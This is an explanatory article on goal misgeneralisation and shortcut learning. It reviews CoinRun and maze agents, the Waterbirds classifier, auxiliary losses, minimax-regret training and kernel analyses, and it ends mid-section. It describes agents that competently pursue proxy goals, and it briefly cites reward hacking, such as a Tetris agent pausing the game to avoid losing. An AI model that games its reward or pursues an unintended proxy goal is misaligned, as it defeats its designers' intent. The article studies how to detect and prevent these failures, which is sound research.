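# Whether auxiliary training tasks reduce goal misgeneralisation, and how persistent shortcuts are detected

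## What are goal misgeneralisation, shortcuts and auxiliary tasks?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training reward was correct. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a model (the "agent") tries actions and training makes those that led to reward more likely. The agent started each level at the left. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

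The agent learned to finish these levels competently. For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Collecting the coin was the intended goal, meaning the goal the designers want the model to pursue. Running right was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earns about the same reward in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. The agent had no way to distinguish the two goals from the training levels, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

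Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on different mixtures of levels from this game. Goal misgeneralisation fell greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and it fell further with more randomisation. The team normally trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels in which running right could miss the coin. Such a level is a distinguishing example, a training case in which following the proxy goal gives a worse result than following the intended one.

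An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so the researchers also estimated how often a policy blind to the coin would miss it. Even with no displaced coins in training, their agent missed the coin less often than that, which suggests the coin influenced it slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found no such influence, because their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. They also found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere.

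In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. This variation worked less well than scattering coins over a whole level, perhaps because going to cheese a few squares from the corner differs little from going to the corner itself.

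In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only path to the gem ran through the red line). This is misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward did not distinguish between those two goals.

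### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The model earns low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare the probability of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions the model produces, under two mixtures of policies. p_agt(τ) is its probability under a mixture of agents that each optimise some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of "devices", which are policies that optimise nothing in particular. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. This test works in a small grid world, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the test requires choosing a prior over goals.

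Shah and colleagues' definition is looser and covers any learning system. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, that behaviour can be viewed as performing the goal's task well. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

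One of their examples involves no game or reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, with an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. Every sample expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Gopher could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering, rather than the goal stated in the prompt.

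Another example from the same paper shows both a loss of capability and goal misgeneralisation in one agent. The agent moved through a three-dimensional world and earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it could discover by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them as they arrived. An agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The competent agent scored much lower, which is the main reason for treating goal misgeneralisation as a separate problem.

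Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming, or reward hacking, where the designers wrote down the wrong reward and the model scores well on it while doing something they dislike. A model with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. We can tell the two apart by asking how the training reward would have rated the behaviour, but this can be hard to answer. For example, InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. That looks like a misgeneralised goal of being informative even when that is harmful. But the people who rated its training answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rated the advice highly. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided, which seems right.

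In their simplest example, correct feedback can still teach an assistant the wrong goal. The assistant learns to book flights from a user's past choices by weighting cost, number of stops and night travel. The user dislikes all three, with true weights (−1, −5, −3). The weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive night flights, explain the two recorded choices equally well. An assistant that happens to learn the second set books the worst flight on the next list. The recorded choices were genuine, but there were too few to rule out the wrong weights.

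Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without the designers moving anything in the environment. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it gained reward for eating apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. When the agent was run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after most of the monsters were gone. The training data did contain evidence against shields as a goal, since the agent had been rewarded for eating apples and never directly for collecting shields. But this evidence was too weak to correct the agent, because preferring shields reduced its reward so little in short episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem. In another example, an agent that never stopped learning became good at chopping down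 trees and felled nearly all of them. It learned to leave enough for regrowth only after a long period without reward.

According to Langosco and colleagues, such failures occur only if the training environment is varied enough to produce robust abilities and some proxy correlates with the intended goal during training but not later. Both conditions are common. They expect a model to learn the proxy when it uses simpler features or brings more frequent reward, though this calls for some formal theory. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the broader question of whether an agent's training history can predict its behaviour in unseen environments, and compares more than 100 training pipelines on over 250 such environments each.

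### Shortcuts in classifiers

Image classifiers had shown a similar problem for years. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named it shortcut learning and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Such a rule works on the training distribution (the mix of cases that training draws from) by using a feature unrelated to the intended task. In the paper's toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use their location.

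At least three rules solve that training set: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule a network has learned. The network's design partly determines which one it learns. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image.

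The usual test bed for this problem is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature because it determines the right answer, and the background is the spurious feature because it correlates with the right answer in training but not in general.

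Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It matters because average accuracy can be high even when the model often fails on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. In a similar experiment, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies the worst group as waterbirds on land, the rarest group in the training set, with 56 of the 4,795 images.

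Those 56 images are distinguishing examples, and the network classified all of them correctly in training. It presumably memorised them, since it did so poorly on new waterbirds on land. After one pass through the training data, with little time to memorise, an ordinary network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, about what one would expect from a classifier of backgrounds. The images contain enough information to learn a better rule. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% when Sagawa and colleagues gave the training procedure each image's group, minimised the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, and added a strong penalty against fitting every image perfectly.

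The Waterbirds classifier failed even though 5% of each class were exceptions, whereas exceptions in 2% of levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Evidently, the absolute number of distinguishing examples and whether the model can memorise them matter as well as their share.

Researchers still use Waterbirds, but more carefully. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels and on one where the mix of species within the rare group changes between training and test. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy under that change. A good worst-group score therefore measures performance on predefined groups but gives little evidence of how a method handles variation within them.

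### How far the analogy goes

In both a classifier that relies on the background and an agent that runs to the right, the training signal was correct, but two rules satisfied it about equally well and the model learned the one nobody intended. Shah and colleagues therefore count several well-known shortcuts as misgeneralised goals: a skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers in the photograph, a pneumonia classifier that responded to which hospital had taken the X-ray, and a wolf-husky classifier that responded to snow.

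A classifier's goal is hard to separate from its ability. If a network labels a gull in a forest as a landbird, it can be described either as bad at recognising birds or as good at recognising forests. Goal and ability are easier to separate in an agent. Langosco and colleagues note that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. The CoinRun agent's behaviour showed that it understood how its environment worked but not what earned reward.

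An agent's proxy can be a means to its reward, whereas a classifier's proxy, such as a pond for a duck, is only correlated with the label. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely went after all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. An agent also acts many times in a row, so a wrong goal can lead it into states far worse than a single wrong label.

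The term "shortcut" is also broader than "goal misgeneralisation" in one way. Geirhos and colleagues use it to include reward hacking, such as an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Reward hacking comes from a fault in the reward, so it falls outside goal misgeneralisation. Experiments on Waterbirds and similar datasets are therefore decent evidence about which features a network picks up when several would work, but considerably weaker evidence about what an agent will pursue.

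### Auxiliary tasks

An auxiliary task is a task or loss that designers add in training to influence what the model learns, not because they need its output. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and training adjusts the model to lower it. With one auxiliary task the total is

L = L_main + λ · L_aux

where the weight λ sets how much the added task counts. In the usual arrangement the body of the network turns each input into a shared representation, the internal features that all the tasks use, and a separate output "head" for each task reads that representation. Training one model on several tasks at once is multitask learning. Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, describe auxiliary learning as the special case in which only one of the tasks matters in the end. The others may be, in the words of *Auxiliary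 Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018), "of minor interest or even irrelevant for the application".

Designers can even throw the auxiliary head away after training. *TME-ContextNet* (2026), a system that outlines and classifies cell nuclei in medical images, does so, and works out what the discarded head contributes. Let θ be the shared parameters, g the gradient of the main loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and a the gradient of the auxiliary loss. One training step of size η moves the parameters to θ′ = θ − η(g + λa), and the main loss changes by

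L_main(θ′) − L_main(θ) = −η‖g‖² − ηλ⟨g, a⟩ + O(η²)

The first term is the progress the main task would have made alone, and the second is the effect of the auxiliary task. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product ⟨g, a⟩ is positive and the main loss falls faster. If they conflict, the main loss falls more slowly. However, faster progress on the main task doesn't show that the model is learning the intended feature. In CoinRun, for example, the training loss is about equally low for an agent that runs right and for one that fetches the coin.

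The same caution applies to much of the evidence that auxiliary tasks help. Goldfeder and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. The network's accuracy at naming the broad category was 71.9% without an auxiliary task and 75.5% when a second head had to name the exact class. But the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so a shortcut would have helped on both. They also warn that a poorly chosen auxiliary task can harm the main one.

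Language models use the same weighted sum, generally without separate heads, since every task produces text. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned models to find the best move in a chess position and added two auxiliary tasks, predicting the position after a move and naming legal moves. For a 14-billion-parameter model that read positions as board diagrams, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 22.6%, about the same gain as from tripling the number of best-move examples. When each model was tested on positions in a notation it had not trained on, the auxiliary tasks also improved accuracy in five of six comparisons. The sixth shows that they can evidently help on the training distribution and hurt outside it. They raised accuracy in the familiar notation from 17.2% to 18.5% but lowered it in the unfamiliar one from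 15.2% to 7.7%.

Five kinds of auxiliary task bear on shortcuts and proxy goals:

- reconstruction, in which the model has to reproduce its input from the shared representation
- labels from related tasks, in which a second head predicts some other fact about the same input, like the exact classes in CIFAR-100
- prediction or control tasks for agents, such as predicting coming observations or learning to bring about a particular change in them
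- text-generation losses, which keep a language model practising the production of text while it learns something else
- penalties on explanations or internal concepts, which raise the loss when the model bases its answer on something the designers have ruled out

An auxiliary task can change which features a model encodes and which it relies on. A model encodes a feature if one can read information about it from the model's internal state, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained for that purpose. It relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes.

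An auxiliary loss on a shared representation most directly affects what the model encodes, which may not be the feature the designers care about. The sphere-visiting agent that followed the anti-expert was trained with such a loss, to predict its partner's relative position. It received no reward for following the partner. Shah and colleagues did not set out to test the loss, so this case doesn't show whether the loss strengthened the habit of following or made no difference, but the loss clearly did not prevent the habit.

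## What can an auxiliary task add when the reward fits two goals?

If the intended goal and a proxy goal earn the same reward in training, the reward gives the model no basis for pursuing one rather than the other. An auxiliary task can then help by supplying evidence that distinguishes the goals, or by changing which solution training tends to reach. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) identifies when the training reward is compatible with both goals. It does not study auxiliary losses, but its framework shows what such a loss would have to change.

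### When a near-optimal agent can pursue the proxy

In this framework, an environment is a collection of levels, such as mazes with different walls and cheese positions. A policy's return in a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible.

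In the mouse and cheese example, if the proxy goal is instead to reach the top left corner, a maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can satisfy the proxy goal without getting the cheese by going to the corner and staying there until time runs out. A maze is distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy fails at the true goal, even if others succeed. If walls cut off the corner, for example, all policies are equally good for the proxy goal, including one that fetches the cheese.

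A share α of training levels is C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. At deployment, the share of C-distinguishing levels is β, which is larger than α. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

In practice, training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it finds one whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Their Theorem 1 is about ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance will, at deployment, be optimal for the proxy goal but fall more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal.

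A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. These levels make up only a share α of training, so the policy's average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.95 and C = 0.5. The proxy policy loses at most 0.01 of return in training, which the tolerance allows, but more than 0.475 at deployment. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level loses more than αC on average in training, so a tolerance of αC (here 0.005) or less would rule it out. Designers can meet this condition by optimising more thoroughly or by raising the share of distinguishing levels in training.

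Theorem 1 shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. Whether training finds the proxy policy depends on the biases of the learning process, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of their theory.

### Minimax expected regret

They propose a different training objective that does not depend on α. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy π whose expected regret G is smallest under the worst distribution of levels Λ:

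min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

This is like a game between the agent and an adversary that picks the levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the agent's regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, and the agent then has to learn to look for cheese.

Theorem 2 shows that any policy within ε of the optimum for this minimax objective is also within ε of the best return on every deployment distribution over the same levels, including those made up almost entirely of distinguishing levels. An agent that can see the whole level can in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution is within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary falls short of the worst case by η, the guarantee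 weakens only to ε + η.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. Some levels then have unavoidable regret, and the agent has no incentive to push its regret in other levels below that amount. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning stagnates as a result. Once the agent reaches the regret bound in every level, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a refined objective like that paper's could fix this.

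The adversary needs to maximise regret rather than minimise return, because an adversary that minimises return can pick unsolvable levels. In one set of maze experiments, about 80% of the levels such an adversary stored under most training mixes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels the generator produced. Agents trained this way performed badly even in non-distinguishing levels.

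However, calculating regret exactly requires the optimal policy, so researchers have to use rough estimates in complex environments, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out.

### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three small grid worlds. The first was the cheese-in-the-corner maze. In the second, the cheese was on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and away from it in distinguishing ones, and the episode ended when the mouse reached either. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in non-distinguishing levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The team varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%.

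The researchers sampled levels at random from the fixed mix for ordinary training. For regret-based training, they stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. One regret-based method, PLR, could only replay levels it had already sampled. Another, ACCEL, also made edited copies of stored levels. They gave each method either a realistic estimate of regret, based on the highest return the agent had achieved in a level, or an exact calculation of the best possible return.

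In the corner maze and in keys and chests, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent it, and in CoinRun 2% was largely enough. These results suggest that no single share is safe across environments. The failing agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels and earned a high proxy return in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their abilities.

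All the regret-based methods generalised correctly in the corner maze at α = 1%. ACCEL with exact regret generalised correctly in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000. It succeeded because the adversary made rare distinguishing levels much more common in training.

The realistic estimate of regret was less reliable. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training, apparently because an agent seldom gets a high return by chance when there are few chests, so the best return seen so far understates what is possible. When α was zero, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to replay or copy, so ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

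The researchers also trained agents for longer in the dish environment. At α = 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralisation after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

All of this assumes that the reward is reliable in levels that distinguish the two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that designers may well specify the reward wrongly in such unusual cases. The adversary can find a maze where the cheese is not in the corner, but someone must already have written a reward for reaching the cheese there. If the reward were for reaching the corner instead, regret-based training would presumably reinforce the proxy goal more efficiently than ordinary training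 does.

### Losses that both solutions minimise

Suppose two settings of a network's parameters, θ_int and θ_prox, both minimise the main training loss. With θ_int the network pursues the intended goal, and with θ_prox it pursues the proxy goal. Now add an auxiliary loss L_aux with a positive weight λ.

If θ_int and θ_prox can also both minimise L_aux, both minimise the total loss, because neither term can go any lower. This holds for every λ, however thoroughly the designers optimise. The auxiliary loss can therefore affect the outcome only through the bias of learning, which is training's tendency to reach some minimisers rather than others.

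When the auxiliary task has its own head, both solutions can easily minimise its loss. For example, a CoinRun agent might have a second head that has to reconstruct the screen. The network's body must then encode the coin's position, but the head that chooses actions can ignore it and always run right. Both losses can be as low as they would be for an agent that fetches the coin. So if a reconstruction task reduces shortcut use in an experiment without adding examples that distinguish the two goals, the most likely reason is that it changed the bias of learning.

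The premise can fail when the shared body is small. Suppose the main task has two solutions, A and B, and the auxiliary task can use A's internal features but not B's. If the body can't hold both sets of features, a network that solves both tasks has to use A. Modern networks usually have spare capacity, though, so designers shouldn't count on the auxiliary task to rule out B.

An auxiliary task can do more if it brings in new information. Research on classifiers supports the idea that extra information is needed to choose between two goals that both fit the reward. *ZIN* (2022) studies how to find features whose relation to the label stays stable across environments when there is no record of which environment each example came from. Its method uses extra information about each example to divide the data into environments in which the spurious features behave differently. The paper gives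 conditions on this information that are sufficient to identify the stable features and, in a fairly general setting, also necessary. An earlier method instead gave each example its own independent weight, which violates these conditions and may fail.

The most direct remedy is to add distinguishing examples, on which the intended rule and the shortcut differ. This raises α in Theorem 1. But when each task has its own head, distinguishing examples for the auxiliary task constrain the main head only indirectly, through the shared body. A disagreement loss, which trains heads to give different answers to the same inputs, also needs inputs on which the rule and the shortcut differ.

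Designers can also choose a target that the model cannot predict without the core feature. In Waterbirds, a second head could name the species of bird. The background might narrow down the species, but it can't separate a gull from a mallard when both appear on water, so the body has to encode something about the bird. The main head may still use the background instead of that information.

### An illustration with two features

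A small invented example can show how an auxiliary task might still help when it leaves both solutions available. Let the correct answer be y = +1 or −1. The core feature c and the spurious feature s both equal y in training. The shared representation contains a_c·c and a_s·s, where the scales a_c and a_s measure how strongly each feature appears. A linear head with weights w_c and w_s gives the output

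f = w_c·a_c·c + w_s·a_s·s

The head fits every training example perfectly if w_c·a_c + w_s·a_s = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including one that uses only c and one that uses only s. If gradient descent on squared error starts with both weights at zero, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. Each gradient step is proportional to (a_c, a_s), so the weights keep that proportion throughout and end at w_i = a_i/(a_c² + a_s²). Feature i then supplies this share of the output:

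share_i = a_i² / (a_c² + a_s²)

If the spurious feature flips, so that s = −y, the output for a case with y = +1 is the core share minus the spurious share.

| Scale of core feature | Scale of spurious feature | Core share | Spurious share | Output after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

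With scales of 2 and 1, the head still gives the right answer after the flip, but by a smaller margin. With equal scales it gives no answer, and with reversed scales it gives the wrong one. All four heads fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss would not distinguish them. The model in the last row still encodes the core feature, though it hardly relies on it. A probe trained on cases where the features disagree could read c without error, because the example has no noise.

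An auxiliary task that strengthens the core feature in the shared representation can therefore correct the answer without ruling out the shortcut. If it raised a_c from 1 to 3 while a_s stayed at 2, the output after the flip would go from −0.60 to about 0.38. But an auxiliary task that strengthened the spurious feature would do equal harm. Designers need to know which feature the task strengthens, and by how much relative to the other.

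By contrast, if training includes even one distinguishing example, where s = −y, a perfect fit requires w_s = 0. But imperfect training may still leave the shortcut in place. Suppose 1% of cases are distinguishing and the head has the weights from the third row. Its output on those cases is −0.6 instead of 1, which contributes 0.01 × 1.6² = 0.0256 to the mean squared error. A training run that stops once the error falls below 0.03 could keep these weights. Theorem 1 allows this when α is small enough.

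Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar structure. In the main version of their dish environment, the agent's input gave the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times. They repeated the dish's position to encourage the agent to use it. In the example above, six copies of a feature count as a_s² = 6, which gives the dish 6/7 of the output.

When they showed the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish made ordinary training considerably more prone to goal misgeneralisation, although they added no new information and did not change the reward. The regret-based methods did about equally well with or without the extra copies, since they could still find and multiply the distinguishing levels. A deep network trained by reinforcement learning is much more complicated than the two-weight head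 in the example, so the example predicts at most the direction of the effect.

### Why learning favours some features

The scales were given in the example, but in a real network they depend on its design, starting parameters and data. The neural tangent kernel helps us study which features a network will favour. A training step that reduces the error on one picture changes the network's parameters, and therefore also its output on other pictures. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how strongly a step on example x′ moves the output on example x. Formally, it is the inner product of the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the parameters.

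For a whole training set, these numbers form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples, each of which the network learns at its own speed, and the eigenvalue λ_i sets that speed. In a very wide network the kernel stays nearly constant during training. If such a network starts with outputs of zero and trains on squared error, the fraction of the error along pattern i that remains after time t is

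e^(−ηλ_i t)

where η is the learning rate. For two patterns with eigenvalues 4 and 1, only 1.8% of the error on the faster pattern is left when 37% remains on the slower one. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to inputs outside the training set. In the two-feature example, if c and s varied independently, the eigenvalues for the head would be a_c² and a_s². The shares of 0.8 and 0.2 are these eigenvalues divided by their sum.

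Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the kernel to analyse linear networks, which have no activation function between layers. They assumed that the data form clusters and that most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Let cluster k have a share π_k of the data and a mean vector of length m_k, let the means be at right angles, and let σ² be the average variance within clusters. The eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is then

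λ_k = σ² + π_k·m_k²

For means of similar length, the network learns the directions of larger clusters faster. Those are the clusters in which the shortcut works.

Faster learning alone would matter little if the other features eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues therefore also derived the size of the weight that a fully trained linear network places on each direction:

|w_k| = π_k·m_k / (σ² + π_k·m_k²)

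Suppose two clusters each hold 47.5% of the data, two others each hold 2.5%, and all means have length 1. If σ² = 1, the weight is about 0.32 for a large cluster and 0.024 for a small one, a ratio of 13 to 1. If σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. With no variance within clusters, the weights are equal. The preference for the shortcut therefore persists after training because examples within a cluster differ.

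This helps explain an apparent conflict with *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), another kernel analysis. That paper proves that linear networks have no bias towards more available features (roughly, those that are easier for a network to learn), whereas networks with ReLU, a common activation function, do. According to Lim and colleagues, the earlier analysis assumed very small variance within clusters, and under that assumption a cluster's size does not affect its final weight in their model either.

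Lim and colleagues also tested a popular remedy for shortcuts, an added loss that penalises large outputs. Some researchers had blamed shortcuts on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because it pushes a network towards the largest possible margin between its decision boundary and the training examples. For linear networks trained on squared error, Lim and colleagues proved that the penalty does not move the decision boundary. With cross-entropy, a very strong penalty moves the boundary to where squared error would have put it. Since squared error also favours the shortcut, controlling the margin is not a complete solution.

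The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues started with ResNet-18, a standard image network that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it on the Waterbirds dataset. The network classified 93% of waterbirds correctly when they were on water, but only 47% when they were on land. It also misclassified 24% of landbirds as waterbirds when they were on water, but under 1% when they were on land. The network evidently used both the bird and the background.

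The researchers then defined a "shortcut label" to match these predictions, which counts only waterbirds on water as waterbirds. This label aligned better with the kernel's top eigenvectors than the correct label did. But the network's test predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the correct label. After 1,000 updates with cross-entropy, the reported gap in alignment was 0.0153 ± 0.045 over five runs, so the variation exceeded the gap. The gap was much clearer on coloured digits, at 0.0977 ± 0.0129. These results are compatible with the theory, but the Waterbirds results do little to confirm it.

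The same paper contains more direct evidence that training on another task can change which feature a network relies on. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the network relied mainly on the shortcut, and the shortcut label aligned better with the kernel than the correct label did. After pretraining on ImageNet, the correct label aligned better and the network relied more on it, although the biased pictures were the same. However, pretraining happens before the main task rather than alongside it. ImageNet also already contains labelled dogs and cats, which makes it an unusually favourable choice of extra task.

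## How does a reconstruction task favour the intended features?

A reconstruction task, in which a network rebuilds its input, adds no examples that distinguish the core feature from the shortcut, so it can help only by favouring the core feature in the shared representation. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) worked out when this should happen and tested the idea on image and text classifiers. Reconstruction worked very well on artificial data, but most of the gains on real data were small, and reconstruction may not have caused them.

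### Why a classifier prefers the shortcut

The artificial data follow a model that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Each example has a correct label y and a spurious attribute s, both either +1 or −1. The classifier sees only a noisy version of each:

x_core = y + noise with variance σ²_core

x_spur = s + noise with variance σ²_spur

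Kulkarni and colleagues generated 1,000 examples. In 900 of them s equals y, and in the other 100 it is the opposite. They set the variance to 0.6 for the core feature and 0.1 for the spurious feature, so the core feature measures y less precisely than the spurious feature measures s.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x_core is right about 90% of the time. So is one that uses only the sign of x_spur, because s matches the label in 90% of examples. A least-squares classifier that uses both features is right about 94% of the time overall. Its weight on each feature is proportional to the feature's average within the class y = +1, divided by its variance within that class. For the core feature this is 1/0.6 = 1.67. For the spurious feature the average is 0.8, because s is sometimes −1, and the variance is 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46, which gives 0.8/0.46 = 1.74. When s and y disagree, the spurious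 term slightly outweighs the core term and accuracy drops to about 48%.

The spurious feature gets this much weight because it has so little noise. If its noise variance were also 0.6, its weight would be 0.83, half that of the core feature. The shortcut also raises average accuracy, so ordinary training rewards using it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regularised linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on the training distribution.

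A further effect favours the shortcut in large models. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model able to memorise its training set tends towards solutions that require less memorising. Using the precise spurious feature leaves only the exceptions to memorise, which may be far fewer examples than the noisy core feature would leave.

### What reconstruction rewards

Now suppose that we add noise to a feature x, giving x̃ = x + ε, and ask a model to recover x by multiplying x̃ by a weight w. The loss is

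½ E[(x − w·x̃)²]

Setting its derivative to zero gives w = E[x·x̃] / E[x̃²]. The added noise is independent of x and averages zero, so the numerator is E[x²] and the denominator is E[x²] + σ²_noise. Each feature is centred on +μ or −μ, so E[x²] = σ² + μ². The best weight for feature i is therefore

w_i = (σ_i² + μ_i²) / (σ_i² + μ_i² + σ²_noise)

With μ = 1 and added noise of variance 1, the weight is 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52 for the spurious one. The core feature gets more weight because it varies more, which makes its noisy value a more reliable guide to its true value when both features receive the same amount of noise. The classifier instead gives more weight to the spurious feature.

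The labels play no part in this formula. Reconstruction favours the core feature here only because that feature varies more.

### Why the shared layer has to be small

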